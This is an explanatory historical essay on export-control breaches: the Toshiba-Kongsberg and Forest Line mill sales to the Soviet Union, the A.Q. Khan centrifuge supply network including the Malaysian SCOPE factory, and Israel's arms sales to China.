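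Only the French inquiry led to reported arrests. In April 1988 the French authorities disclosed that they had detained four people under an anti-espionage law, including the president of Forest Line and the chairman of its bankrupt parent company. That August, the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Probing Illegal Exports to Soviet Union* cited unnamed American officials as saying that the firm had obtained licenses with false applications and had kept selling until at least 1986. The mills could reportedly make aircraft fuselages and turbine blades for jet engines. Stephen Bryen of the Pentagon, who did not name the company but was apparently referring to this case, said that much more was involved than in the Toshiba affair. No trial had taken place at that point.

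### Did the mills make Soviet submarines quiet?

Navies find submerged submarines mainly by listening for them. During the 1970s the US Navy became very good at this, partly because faster computers could pick out faint sounds from the noise of the sea. In the 1980s Soviet submarines became harder to hear, and American officials disagreed about why.

Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defense, emphasized the propeller mills. Some in Congress and the Pentagon argued that the mills had cut the noise of Soviet submarines to a twentieth of its former level. They supported this with a story that American submarines had followed a noisy Soviet boat to port and found it much quieter when it came out. One Pentagon official estimated that the Soviets had gained seven to ten years in propeller development and that the United States would need $25 billion to $30 billion over fifteen to twenty years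 to recover. Senator Jesse Helms said that NATO could once hear a Soviet submarine from 200 miles away but now could hear it from only 10.

The cost estimates ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion, which suggests that nobody had a reliable method. The CIA officer recalls that many people in the Defense Department used and leaked the agency's information to argue for much more spending on submarines and ways to detect them. According to Wicken, the Navy had spent or budgeted $15 billion for new detection systems between 1983 and 1987, and that program began before anyone in Washington knew of the mills.

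John Lehman, the navy secretary, blamed a different leak. John Walker, a Navy warrant officer, had sold secrets to the Soviet Union for 17 years, and Moscow had learned from him how easily the Americans could track its submarines. Wrubel links the two explanations, writing that Walker's information led the Soviets to seek better tools for making propellers.

Wicken's first argument against the strong claim concerns the source of the noise. Submarine noise comes from the machinery, the propeller and water flowing along the hull. Norway's military leadership and other specialists considered machinery the main source in nuclear submarines, and better propellers do not make machinery quieter. The improvement was also gradual. Researchers at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, a government laboratory, thought that many small changes had halved the noise about every three years. At that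 rate, noise falls to a twentieth in thirteen years without any sudden breakthrough.

American naval officers held similar views. Vice Admiral Bruce DeMars, who was responsible for submarine warfare, described the Soviet gains as "more evolutionary than revolutionary." The timing of the Oscar class fits his description. The Norwegian chief of defense counted it among the new, quieter types, and the Soviet Navy introduced it in 1981, two years before Toshiba Machine's first mill left Japan.

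Wicken concludes that the nine-axis mills at the center of the scandal probably made propellers for aircraft carriers rather than submarines. By June 1987 some American officials had reached the same view, according to a Japanese newspaper that Wrubel cites, and thought the five-axis mills from Toshiba Machine's second sale had made the submarine propellers. Wicken thinks Forest Line's mills, with Kongsberg controllers, more probably made them. Toshiba Machine employees who visited the Baltic yard said they had seen a Forest Line machine cutting a "very twisted propeller" suited to a quiet submarine. They had an obvious interest in pointing to a French competitor, but their story agrees with the Norwegian records. If five-axis mills were the decisive technology, the yard had apparently acquired it in the mid-1970s.

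There is still a reasonable case that the sales did harm by speeding up production. Soviet scientists had published important work on propeller design by 1974, and Norwegian and apparently American experts thought that Soviet workers could finish good propellers by hand, as American yards still largely did. But hand finishing is slow, and the Soviet Union had about 300 submarines. Erik Klippenberg, who led the Norwegian experts studying the damage, argued that automatic mills let the yard produce quiet propellers in quantity and so re-equip the fleet much sooner. Assistant Navy Secretary Melvyn Paisley said that the Soviets had neither stolen nor bought most of their submarine advances from the United States, but he made an exception for production technology.

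Wicken had no access to classified measurements and says his study is not a technical assessment. He was also writing in a country that wanted to limit the blame attached to Kongsberg, although he relies heavily on American naval officers, who had no such interest. This evidence indicates that the mills probably increased the output of good propellers by an unknown amount, but it does not support the claim that they alone made Soviet submarines quiet.

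### The disputed evidence against Toshiba Corporation

Toshiba Corporation owned just over half of Toshiba Machine. It said in its defense that it had known nothing about the subsidiary's sales to the Soviet Union, and Tokyo argued against sanctions on the same grounds. The lawyers Toshiba Corporation had hired also concluded this in their September 1987 report.

In August the CIA had already briefed the White House and the State Department on new evidence that Toshiba Corporation, independently of Toshiba Machine, had transferred significant microelectronic technology to Eastern Europe since at least 1979. The 1990 article calls the evidence strong but not conclusive. The Defense Intelligence Agency reached the same conclusion, but it used the same material, so its agreement is not independent evidence.

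The administration passed the charge to Tokyo, which promised a full investigation and by October had denied any wrongdoing. Many officials in Washington opposed sanctions, wanted to believe the denial and hoped the issue would fade. But the CIA had given Congress the same briefing, which supporters of sanctions used against them, and both sides leaked the parts that helped their case.

Pressure on the CIA to revise its assessment peaked in March 1988. An assistant secretary of defense complained that the agency was convicting Toshiba in the *Washington Times*, and another defense official said that it should report only what it could prove in court. The officer who wrote the article briefed an interagency group on all the evidence. Colin Powell, the national security adviser, reportedly left unconvinced and worried that the case was thin, while another senior official remarked that the United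 States had sent troops into countries on less evidence.

The agency did not change its view, but the declassified article does not describe the evidence in enough detail for an outsider to judge it. The charge against the parent company therefore remains a disputed allegation. It would have been hard to settle anyway, because prosecutors may be unable to use evidence that persuades intelligence analysts if they cannot reveal its source.

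### Penalties and reforms

The companies' own governments acted first. On 15 May 1987 Japan barred Toshiba Machine from all trade with 14 Soviet-bloc countries for a year, which King's College London estimates cost the company more than $100 million. Japan also barred C. Itoh from selling machine tools to those countries for three months and gave Wako Koeki a warning. Police arrested two Toshiba Machine executives later that month. Toshiba Machine's president resigned, and on 1 July the chairman and the president of its parent, Toshiba Corporation, also resigned, although both denied knowing about the sales. In 1988 a Japanese court convicted Toshiba Machine.

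Norway closed Kongsberg's trading subsidiary, ended the company's business with the Warsaw Pact and replaced its chief executive. Prosecuting individuals was harder. Breaking CoCom's rules was not a crime under Norwegian law, so prosecutors could only charge Green with giving the trade ministry false information. The Office of Management and Budget's *Department of State Position Papers on Mandatory Trade Sanctions* (1987) records that a two-year time limit on export offenses expired on 4 June 1987, while the investigation was still new. Only one of the eight people under investigation had been charged by then. King's College London says that the company's links to the state made investigators reluctant to investigate further. That may be true of the first inquiry, but it hardly fits the October report, because the police had charged three people by then.

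Members of Congress wanted the United States to punish the companies as well. On 16 June the House voted 415 to 1 to seek compensation from Japan and Norway, and several members smashed a Toshiba radio in front of television cameras. The Senate voted 92 to 5 for an amendment that would have banned most Toshiba imports, which were worth up to $4 billion a year. The trade deficit with Japan was a major reason for this support. Wicken points out that the sanctions appealed to people worried about Soviet submarines, exporters who wanted to force open the Japanese market, and protectionists who wanted to close the American one. Toshiba's lawyers complained that the United States had not singled out the British, French or West German companies that had also sold strategic equipment.

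The Reagan administration opposed mandatory sanctions and preferred penalties it could adjust. The State Department argued that mandatory sanctions would discourage allies from cooperating just as Japan and Norway were tightening their controls, and would invite retaliation. The administration had already refused to renew a distribution license for one of Toshiba's American subsidiaries, and the Pentagon had restricted new contracts with both companies.

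Congress passed milder sanctions anyway, in the Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act of August 1988. For three years the act barred the US government from buying from Toshiba Corporation, Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk and the two subsidiaries involved, with exceptions including spare parts and essential military supplies. Its import ban applied only to the subsidiaries, so Toshiba could keep selling televisions and computers to American consumers.

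The reforms in Japan and Norway probably mattered more to CoCom than the sanctions did. A Japanese law of September 1987 raised the maximum prison term for export violations from three years to five and the maximum trade ban from one year to three. It also covered the illegal export of services, such as the installation work in Leningrad. MITI promised to increase its export-control staff from 34 to 80, while the US Commerce Department alone had about 500. Japan and the United States also began joint research on detecting submarines, and Norway offered similar cooperation.

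Norway had even fewer people, with only six officials overseeing export licenses, and proposed to add four. Its government drafted a law that would extend the time limit for prosecutions to ten years and apply to services, know-how and goods in transit. The law would also cover exports to third countries, through which most of Kongsberg's controllers had reached the Soviet Union.

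## Dutch centrifuge designs and the Khan network

Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg lied to their governments because CoCom's lists covered what they were selling. Many of the European companies that helped Pakistan enrich uranium in the same years didn't need to, because the control lists left out many of the ordinary industrial parts that an enrichment plant requires, even though their governments opposed the spread of nuclear weapons. Pakistan was the adversary in this case, although it was also a friend of the United States. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had worked for a Dutch company in the 1970s, knew what to buy. He later sold the same technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

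### Why centrifuge parts are dual-use

A gas centrifuge spins uranium in gas form at very high speed to concentrate uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. According to the Arms Control Association, the same technology can make fuel for power stations or, with further enrichment, material for bombs. Apart from the fast-spinning rotor, a centrifuge consists largely of metal tubes, flanges and casings much like those in oil-drilling or water-treatment equipment. Its motor runs on current from an inverter, a device that ordinary factories also use to control the speed of their machines.

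### What Khan took from Amsterdam

In 1970 Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to develop centrifuges together through a consortium called Urenco. Its Dutch plant was at Almelo, and its main Dutch subcontractor was FDO, an Amsterdam engineering laboratory owned by the Stork group. FDO hired Khan in May 1972. He had grown up in India, moved to Pakistan in 1952 and then studied in West Berlin, the Netherlands and Belgium. Two years after he started work, India tested a nuclear device, and Pakistan's wish for one of its own became urgent.

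The Dutch government investigated Khan in 1979 but kept most of the results secret. VPRO Argos' *Atoomspion Khan stal veel geavanceerdere Nederlandse nucleaire technologie dan tot nu toe* (2005), a press release from a Dutch radio program that had obtained the secret report, quotes the investigators' conclusion that Khan had been able to gather everything FDO knew about centrifuges. When FDO needed some classified reports on how to manufacture parts translated into English, Khan offered to have his wife do it and took the reports home.

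The most sensitive question was whether Khan had learned about the 4M, the most advanced Dutch centrifuge of the time. Dutch ministers had always maintained that he took only outdated designs. The investigators wrote only that he could have seen the 4M drawings. Argos argued that their own appendices removed the doubt, because a handwritten list of Khan's assignments included translating 4M manufacturing reports from 1975 and testing metals and welds for it. The list is good evidence that he knew a lot about the 4M, but it does not show which drawings he copied.

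Khan also knew who made the parts. In 1979 the *Washington Post* reported that he had left with "lists of subcontractors and probably blueprints for the plant," according to Mian (2007), in *A review of Nuclear Black Markets*. The lists may have been as useful as the blueprints, because Pakistan had few factories that could work to the fine tolerances required, and the firms on the lists were already doing so for Urenco. Khan's assignments had also brought him into contact with Henk Slebos, a Dutch businessman who became one of his most important suppliers.

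### What the Dutch authorities knew

Frits Veerman, a technical photographer at FDO, gave the first warning. In mid-1975 Khan asked him to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home. According to the Dutch interior ministry's *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021), a memo on whether the state had wronged Veerman, he then telephoned FDO's parent company anonymously twice that year to report his suspicions about a foreign colleague, and noticed no reaction. Khan went on holiday to Pakistan at the end of 1975 and did not come back.

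In September 1976 the parent company invited Veerman to a meeting, where he gave a detailed account in front of an officer of the BVD, the Dutch security service. The next year Khan wrote to him from Pakistan to ask for photographs of state secrets. Veerman showed the letter to FDO's management. He later told the BVD that a director had wanted it burned, because it would be dangerous for FDO if the police got it. FDO then applied for permission to dismiss him, citing a lack of work, and he lost his job in July 1978. Decades later, the Dutch whistleblowers' authority found that his warnings had probably contributed to his dismissal.

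At least one minister may have known earlier. Ruud Lubbers said in 2005 that he had received information in 1975, when he was economics minister, that Khan was stealing secrets. The government opened no formal inquiry until 1979.

The Netherlands' allies learned of the breach late. In January 1980 a British member of parliament asked Margaret Thatcher why the Dutch had taken four years to tell Britain, a full partner in Urenco. She replied that a Dutch working party had examined how far officials in The Hague understood the significance of Khan's activities, but that she could not discuss its findings because Britain had received the report in confidence (Hansard, 1980).

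The Dutch parliament received a mild public version of the findings in February 1980. According to Kernenergie in Nederland's *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport*, a critical Dutch chronology, the working group said it could not establish beyond doubt that Khan had deliberately taken or passed on secrets, but thought it plausible that Pakistan had obtained sensitive knowledge through him and saved considerable time. The public version did not mention the 4M. The ministries released the fuller text, the Bos working group's *Investigative report Kahn-affair (1979)* (2005), more than 25 years later.

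In 2004 the Dutch foreign minister, Ben Bot, told parliament that the security rules of the 1970s would have been adequate if people had followed them. His letter, *Brief van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2004), lists the changes made since. For example, Urenco now limits knowledge of the technology to those who need it, and the security service vets everyone in a sensitive post. These measures address the theft of designs but not the sale of parts.

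### The firms that supplied Pakistan

Pakistan bought its centrifuge plant as separate components. One of the earliest known suppliers was Van Doorne Transmissie, a Dutch maker of vehicle transmissions that was once a quarter state-owned. Starting in 1976, it sold Pakistan more than 6,000 tubes of specially hard steel, which Pakistan had ordered through its embassy in Bonn. The Dutch government's report did not name the firm, which a law student in Tilburg later identified.

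*The Khan Affair* (1980), a cable from the U.S. Embassy in The Hague to Washington, gives two accounts of how the sale could happen. An economics ministry spokesman said that Van Doorne had kept exporting despite spoken and written warnings. The firm's manager replied that it had acted openly, that anyone could order such tubes anywhere, and that it realized it needed a license only when customs officers sent back 300 tubes in September 1979. Both accounts may be true. A ministry official told the embassy that steel tubing did not generally require a license, but that he expected traders to recognize a possible nuclear use and apply for one. A rule that depends on the seller's judgment is hard to enforce. The ministry also reprimanded the customs service for negligence.

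Britain found the same gap in 1978, when it discovered that Pakistan was trying to buy inverters from Emerson Electric, an American firm with operations in Britain. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal group of exporting countries, had a "trigger list" of goods that members would sell only under international inspection. The list covered only purely nuclear equipment, so it did not include inverters. British diplomats admitted to other members that they had found a "potentially serious loophole." Britain banned inverter exports that November, after at least one shipment had left.

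British officials worried that the order would go to another country. The note in Nonpro Archive's *Pages 99-105 from FCO 372113* (2023) argues for approaching other potential suppliers, both to stop Pakistan from getting the inverters and to protect the British manufacturer's position. CoCom's members had argued about the same problem for decades, but in this case they had no committee in which to settle it.

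The Americans and British approached their allies one at a time. The National Security Archive's *Early Phase of Campaign Brought U.S.-Pakistani Relations to Their "Lowest Ebb"* (2011) describes the replies. Spain and the Netherlands were cooperative. The Swedes doubted they could stop exports of goods not on the list. A West German diplomat said his country had "more than adequate controls over exports," although Pakistan had by then bought significant amounts of dual-use equipment there. He also worried about headlines announcing a nuclear boycott of Pakistan.

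By August 1981 the United States had sent about 300 such protests. In Williamson (1981), *Report on Diplomatic Actions Taken Concerning Foreign, Nuclear-Related Supplies to Pakistan*, an American arms-control official judged the protests relatively successful against the enrichment program. They had stopped shipments of centrifuge rotors from Switzerland and bellows (a flexible part of the rotor) from France, though 1,000 bellows got through. West Germany halted exports of inverters and other items only after repeated requests.

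Williamson's office had drafted the protests, so he was judging his own office's work. He also used a modest standard of success, which was to delay Pakistan and force its engineers to make parts themselves. In December 1978 the CIA had already warned that Pakistan might obtain the main missing components despite all efforts to stop it. Pakistan kept ordering from Dutch firms for another two decades, mostly through Slebos. When it tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, three shipments for Pakistan were waiting at Amsterdam's airport.

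### From buyer to seller

By the mid-1980s Khan was offering to sell the technology he had bought. In January 1984 he met a senior Libyan official and proposed a centrifuge program, which Libya turned down as too demanding. Around the same time, Heinz Mebus, a German engineer, allegedly took part in talks about supplying centrifuge designs to Iran. European technology was now reaching other countries through Pakistan, which had been the target of the controls.

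Fitzpatrick (2007), *Nuclear Black Markets*, summarizes for the US Congress a 2007 dossier on this trade that he edited for the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research institute. He thought the network was unique in offering nearly everything a country needs to make highly enriched uranium, and said its methods blurred the line between private crime and state policy. Much of the trade was not explicitly illegal, and the network put its workshops and shipping centers in countries with weak export laws.

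The most important shipping center was Dubai, where traders could give goods new papers and owners with few questions asked. Khan's agent there was Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan who had met Khan while selling air conditioners to his laboratory. Tahir later told Malaysian police that in 1994 or 1995 he had forwarded two containers of used centrifuges from Pakistan to Iran. An Iranian paid about $3 million in cash, delivered in two briefcases.

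Libya is the best documented customer because it gave up its weapons program in December 2003 and opened its files and sites to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectors. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), Libya reached a first agreement with Khan around 1990. A UN embargo interrupted the deal in 1992, and much of the equipment remained in storage in Dubai. Iranian scientists saw some of the equipment and took delivery of part of it.

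Libya resumed contact with the network in 1995 and received 20 complete centrifuges of a simpler type, with parts for 200 more. In September 2000 it received two centrifuges of an advanced type and then ordered 5,000, later raising the order to 10,000. The network also supplied nearly two tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin, and documents on how to design and make a nuclear weapon.

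Intermediaries subcontracted work on the 10,000 machines to companies in 13 countries or shipped the goods through them, and Khan's laboratory did not make the machines itself. Seven of these countries were Wassenaar members at the time: Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland and Turkey. The others included Liechtenstein, South Africa, Singapore and Malaysia. A country's inclusion does not mean its government knew, and Malaysian police concluded that the governments of the European middlemen's countries did not.

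Fitzpatrick told Congress that Libya could possibly have had a bomb by 2007 if it had not given up the program. The IAEA's findings make that look unlikely. Libya had received no rotors for the advanced machines, and inspectors judged it incapable of making the components of a weapon. Khan's help had a larger effect in Iran, where it allowed engineers to skip many steps. The sales to North Korea are the least documented, since inspectors never had comparable access there. Fitzpatrick says those sales led to the collapse of a 1994 agreement under which North Korea had frozen its plutonium program. Khan confessed in February 2004 to supplying all three countries.

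### The factory in Shah Alam

In November 2003, CIA and MI6 officers told Malaysian police that a factory near Kuala Lumpur had been making centrifuge parts for Libya. The factory, in Shah Alam, belonged to Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE) and employed about 30 permanent staff. Most of what is known about it comes from the Malaysian police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police*, a 12-page report published on 20 February 2004.

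Tahir had married a Malaysian in 1998 and visited Malaysia to look for business. In 2001 he dropped a plan to make the parts in Turkey and offered the work to SCOPE, describing it as a contract for the oil and gas industry. He then recommended a technical consultant, Urs Tinner, whose father, the Swiss engineer Friedrich Tinner, had supplied Khan since the 1980s. Urs Tinner started work full-time in April 2002. He installed machine tools from Britain, France and Taiwan, some of which the factory bought through his father or through his brother Marco's company.

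The factory bought 300 tonnes of aluminum bars and tubes from the Singapore subsidiary of Bikar Metal, a German company. That grade of aluminum was not subject to export controls. According to the factory's records, SCOPE's workers machined it into 14 kinds of component for an order worth about 13 million ringgit (about $3.4 million). Between December 2002 and August 2003, the company sent four shipments to Aryash Trading, a firm in Dubai.

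Dawn reported that SCOPE admitted making the parts but said it had not known their final destination and had believed they were for the oil and gas industries. The police accepted this, pointing out that neither Tahir nor Tinner had declared the real purpose and that specialists at Malaysia's nuclear agencies could not tell from photographs that the parts belonged to a centrifuge.

The police also described behavior that might have made a manager suspicious. Whenever a component was finished, Tinner collected the drawings and erased the copies on the factory's computers, saying this protected trade secrets. When he left in October 2003, he took his computer's hard disk and his personnel file. A delivery note of August 2002 was addressed to Gulf Technical Industries, a Dubai company believed to have once belonged to Peter Griffin, a British associate of Khan, but on Tinner's instructions the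 goods went to a different company. The police did not explain why this note predates the four shipments they counted.

On 4 October 2003, before the CIA and MI6 approached Malaysia, authorities at the Italian port of Taranto searched the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship on its way to Libya. They removed five containers that Tahir had sent from Dubai. The containers held wooden boxes with SCOPE's logo, packed with more than 25,000 aluminum parts. The parts included 2,208 casings, enough for about a fifth of the machines Libya had ordered if each machine took one.

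The search missed some cargo. A sixth container of centrifuge parts reached Libya in March 2004, and Libya reported it itself, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004). Tahir told Malaysian police that aluminum castings and a dynamo from a Turkish supplier had also gone through on the same ship, and that two weeks later he had sent electrical equipment to Libya through Dubai without trouble. The police found this strange and said people should view the seizure with skepticism.

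The police report's conclusions were convenient for the government. SCOPE's owner was Kamaluddin Abdullah, the son of Prime Minister Abdullah Badawi, and the prime minister had received a briefing on the case days after it opened. The opposition leader Lim Kit Siang complained that the police chief had dismissed the allegation as baseless only two weeks before publishing a report that confirmed SCOPE had made the parts. Much of the report dealt with the Europeans involved, and it assigned Bikar Metal the responsibility for reporting the aluminum to the German government and the IAEA if it was a controlled item.

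American officials did not publicly accuse SCOPE's managers of knowing about the scheme. Dawn's *N-trading* recounts that President George W. Bush named Tahir as Khan's "deputy, chief financial officer and money launderer." A SCOPE spokeswoman said that a later statement by John Bolton, another US official, had cleared the company. The available evidence supports the police's main finding that Tahir and Tinner deceived the firm, but no outside body has published a separate inquiry into what its managers knew.

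The finding that SCOPE broke no Malaysian law by exporting the parts is firmer, because the country's atomic energy law did not control parts of this kind.

### Light sentences

The Dutch authorities opened a criminal investigation into Khan, FDO and Van Doorne in 1981. They did not issue an arrest warrant for Khan because Pakistan would not have extradited him. In November 1983 an Amsterdam court sentenced him in his absence to four years in prison. An appeal court overturned the verdict because the summons had gone to the wrong address, and prosecutors never tried him again.

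Slebos already had convictions for illegal exports when he went on trial again in January 2005, over shipments between 1999 and 2002. He received a year in prison, eight months of it suspended, and a fine of €100,000. In a January 2006 debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, the Green member Farah Karimi called the sentence ridiculous for a man who had knowingly helped to spread nuclear technology for 30 years.

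Courts in other countries were not much harsher. Gotthard Lerch, a German who had worked for the vacuum-equipment maker Leybold-Heraeus, was accused of supplying the Libyan project. His first trial in Germany collapsed in 2006. In 2008 a Stuttgart court sentenced him to five and a half years, but he did not return to prison because of the time he had already spent in custody. A Swiss court convicted Friedrich Tinner and his two sons in 2012 under a plea agreement, and they also did not return to prison because of time served.

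Engineers in South Africa had built the piping and control equipment for Libya's 10,000 centrifuges, and a court there gave Gerhard Wisser and Daniel Geiges suspended sentences of 18 and 13 years. Malaysia detained Tahir without trial from 2004 to 2008. Pakistan prosecuted nobody, and Khan's house arrest benefited its government by keeping the Americans and the IAEA from questioning him.

Fitzpatrick counted about 40 people publicly identified as having worked with Khan, only a handful of whom were in prison in mid-2007. He explained that prosecutors could not easily turn intelligence into courtroom evidence, that most countries did not regard export offenses as serious crimes, and that the network had broken no law in some of the countries Khan used. An official in The Hague had raised another difficulty in 1980, telling American diplomats that it would be hard to prove Van Doorne knew what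 the tubes were for.

### Did American intelligence let the network run?

In August 2005 Lubbers, who had become prime minister in 1982, told Argos that the Dutch had twice held back from acting against Khan because the CIA asked them to. Expatica's *CIA asked us to let nuclear spy go* (2005) dates these occasions to 1975 and 1986. According to Dawn's *Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request*, Lubbers said the Americans had wanted to follow Khan and learn more. He added that during the Cold War he had thought Washington had the final say on prosecuting Khan.

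No document confirming this has surfaced. The justice minister, Piet Hein Donner, told parliament he knew of no source for it. During the 2006 debate, the Labour member Blom cited press reports of a weaker version, in which Lubbers had heard nothing from the CIA and therefore assumed he did not need to prosecute. The State Department declined to comment on events so long ago.

The court's file on Khan might have helped, but it had disappeared. The judge who had sentenced him came to suspect that someone had lost it on purpose. The Dutch archives inspectorate thought clerks had more likely destroyed it under the normal rules, but did not rule out other explanations.

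The claim that the CIA let Khan go in 1975 in order to watch him also fits poorly with what Washington seems to have known. The National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* describes the CIA and the State Department as discovering only belatedly, in 1978, how quickly Pakistan was moving. If the claim is true, the CIA either monitored Khan poorly or shared what it learned with few people.

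There is better evidence that the United States knew about Pakistan's purchasing in the 1980s and tolerated it for political reasons. In July 1982 the Reagan administration sent Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to tell Pakistan's ruler that it had "incontrovertible intelligence" about the nuclear program. According to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*, the administration kept the matter secret because publicity could have endangered American aid to Pakistan, a key partner in the war against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. This decision to protect an alliance does not confirm Lubbers's story about letting a suspect go.

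It is unclear whether the CIA let the later sales continue. George Tenet, its director, said in February 2004 that his officers had penetrated the network over several years. Urs Tinner told Swiss television in 2009 that he had worked with American intelligence and tipped it off about the *BBC China*. By then, the Swiss government had destroyed files from his case. If Tinner was an informant while he worked at SCOPE, the CIA may have known about the factory while it was still shipping parts. Waiting would have allowed more parts to reach Libya, but it could have exposed more of Khan's suppliers. Fitzpatrick credits American and British intelligence with putting the network out of business but does not say whether they could have done it sooner.

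### The controls that followed

Pakistan's purchases prompted the first round of reforms. Exporting countries added centrifuge equipment to their nuclear control lists, and in 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, partly at Dutch urging, agreed to control dual-use goods as well. Since 1996 the Dutch government has regularly used a "catch-all" rule that lets it require a license for an unlisted item if it suspects a weapons use. Such a rule would have covered Van Doorne's tubes. The rule did little about factories and ports in countries outside the group, where Khan's associates moved their business.

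In April 2004, six months after the seizure at Taranto, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540. It requires every country to adopt and enforce export controls on materials related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, including controls on goods in transit. But it does not set a common control list or establish a way to check compliance. In 2007 Fitzpatrick called countries' follow-through "feeble, to the point of negligence," and said that only a handful were enforcing controls with thorough investigations and strict penalties. The United Arab Emirates, whose ports had served the network for a decade or more, passed an export-control law later that year.

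Malaysia did not pass its Strategic Trade Act until 2010. The act requires permits to export listed goods and technology or move them through the country, and it regulates brokers like Tahir. It also has a catch-all provision, which Malaysia has since applied to American AI chips. The act closed the gap the SCOPE affair had exposed, but it would not necessarily have stopped Tahir's order. A catch-all provision works only if someone suspects the real use of the goods, and SCOPE's managers said they had suspected nothing.

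## Israel's sales of military technology to China

The Israeli government knew what arms its country was selling to China. The Defense Ministry licensed the sales, and successive prime ministers promoted the largest one. Israel therefore both made the arms and approved their export, much like France when it let a French manufacturer ship propeller mills to Soviet shipyards.

Most of the goods were weapons systems rather than dual-use technology, but the case belongs here because the dispute was about American control over what an ally does with sensitive technology. The United States sought and gained a say even over equipment that Israel had designed without American help.

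Israel has no mutual defense treaty with the United States, but it was named a major non-NATO ally in 1988, and by 2005 it had been the largest recipient of American aid for almost thirty years, according to the Congressional Research Service (2005). Countries that receive American weapons need the State Department's written approval before passing them on, as GAO, the congressional audit office, explained in the 1990s. The rule does not cover weapons an ally built entirely with its own technology, so whether it applied to an Israeli sale depended on where the technology came from.

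### How the trade began

In 1978 Shoul Eisenberg, an Israeli businessman with projects across East Asia, told Israel's defense minister that he could get the country's arms makers into China. The two countries had no diplomatic relations, and Israel banned arms exports to China. *Between Beijing and Washington* (Evron, 2013) describes how Prime Minister Menachem Begin and two of his ministers lifted the ban. The Shah's regime in Iran, a major customer, was collapsing, and they expected no American objection. Eisenberg demanded exclusive rights and a commission of more than 15 percent. In return, he lent his private Boeing 707 to fly Israeli officials and engineers to China in secret.

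By 2000 Israel and China had made more than sixty deals, conservatively estimated to be worth $1 billion to $2 billion. Unconfirmed reports say the sales included tank upgrades, air-to-air missiles, electronic warfare systems and technology from the Lavi, a fighter that Israel had developed with the United States and abandoned in the late 1980s. Some deals reportedly included the know-how to manufacture the equipment.

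Israeli military technology became more valuable to China after June 1989, when the United States and its allies cut off most military technology over the Tiananmen crackdown. Kumaraswamy, in *Israel-China Relations and Phalcon Controversy*, writes that Israel became China's "back door to western technology." He thinks Washington was indifferent to the sales during the Cold War and may have tacitly accepted them, since a stronger China was useful against the Soviet Union.

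Israel's licensing system placed few checks on arms exports. SIBAT, the Defense Ministry unit that issued licenses, was also responsible for promoting those exports, which brought the arms industry more than 70 percent of its income. The licensing process largely left out the foreign ministry, whose diplomats might have warned of trouble with Washington.

### The Patriot inspection

During the 1991 Gulf War the United States provided Israel with two Patriot anti-missile batteries on condition that Israel not share the technology, according to a chronology by the Institute for Palestine Studies. In March 1992 American newspapers reported that Israel might have given China access to that technology, or a missile. Israel denied it, and the Bush administration sent a team of 17 to investigate.

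On 2 April the State Department gave Israel "a clean bill of health on the Patriot issue," according to JTA's *State Dept. Clears Israel on Patriots*. But early in 1993 Robert Gates, the CIA director, still spoke of a "difference of view" with Israel over the matter. Transfers of engineers' knowledge are harder for inspectors to verify than transfers of missiles. A Defense Department official had told the Los Angeles Times (1990) that it was hard to know which of the technology reaching China was Israeli and which was American, because Israel mostly sent technicians rather than hardware.

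The day before the clearance, Sherman Funk, the State Department's inspector general, published a much broader accusation. He wrote that "a major recipient of U.S. military equipment and technology" had made a growing number of unauthorized transfers, and that the department had received information about them since 1983. The public version did not name the country, but pro-Israel activists told JTA that it was clearly Israel. Funk mainly criticized the department's own Bureau of Politico-Military Affairs, which he accused of keeping the information from Congress.

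A censored copy of a classified part of Funk's audit became public in 2011, after an appeal by IRmep, an advocacy group critical of Israel's influence in Washington. IRmep's *Report of Audit* quotes his objection that the department relied entirely on the Israeli government's assurances. American officials could check a shipment to a private Israeli firm only if Israeli officials allowed it. The bureau replied that Funk had assumed a story in an intelligence publication must be true.

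Funk's evidence did not persuade everyone who saw it. A congressional source told JTA that Funk had offered nothing to corroborate the charges and that the American items involved seemed to be things like "screws, nuts and bolts." *Israeli Arms Transfers*, an opinion article in The Christian Science Monitor, reported that an interagency review of much of the same intelligence had found "almost all" the allegations not credible. Menachem Maron, a former director general of Israel's Defense Ministry, admitted that some Israeli products contained ordinary American components. He said that when Washington refused permission to export them, Israel substituted its own parts.

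In 1999, a House committee under Representative Christopher Cox renewed the charge, concluding that Israel had re-exported American avionics and missile guidance technology useful for China's F-10 fighter. The declassified text gave no details, according to J. Weekly, and the State Department had said in 1995 that it had found no evidence of an illegal transfer for the same aircraft. Public evidence therefore does not prove that Israel broke its promises about American technology on any large scale. The weak monitoring that Funk described is better established and persists. Defense News' *Over $13 billion in US military aid to Israel improperly tracked* (2025) reports that a Pentagon audit found inadequate oversight of American weapons in Israel, though the audit concerned wartime record-keeping, not resale.

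### The Phalcon

The next dispute was about the Phalcon, an airborne radar system that Israel had developed itself. It can watch aircraft and ships over a wide area and intercept signals. In 1996 Israel agreed to mount it on Russian-built aircraft for China, which planned to buy four and perhaps as many as eight. The deal was worth about $1 billion. Israel maintained that the system contained no protected American technology, and Evron notes that Washington never challenged this claim.

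American officials objected publicly in 1999, after the first aircraft had arrived in Israel for fitting. They argued that the Phalcon would shift the balance in the Taiwan Strait toward China and could cost American lives if the United States had to fight there. Israelis felt ambushed, because they said they had told Washington about the deal by 1996. According to one account Kumaraswamy cites, the United States had neither formally approved the sale nor objected to it. He blames Israel for failing to notice that American policy had changed once the United States no longer needed China to balance the Soviet Union.

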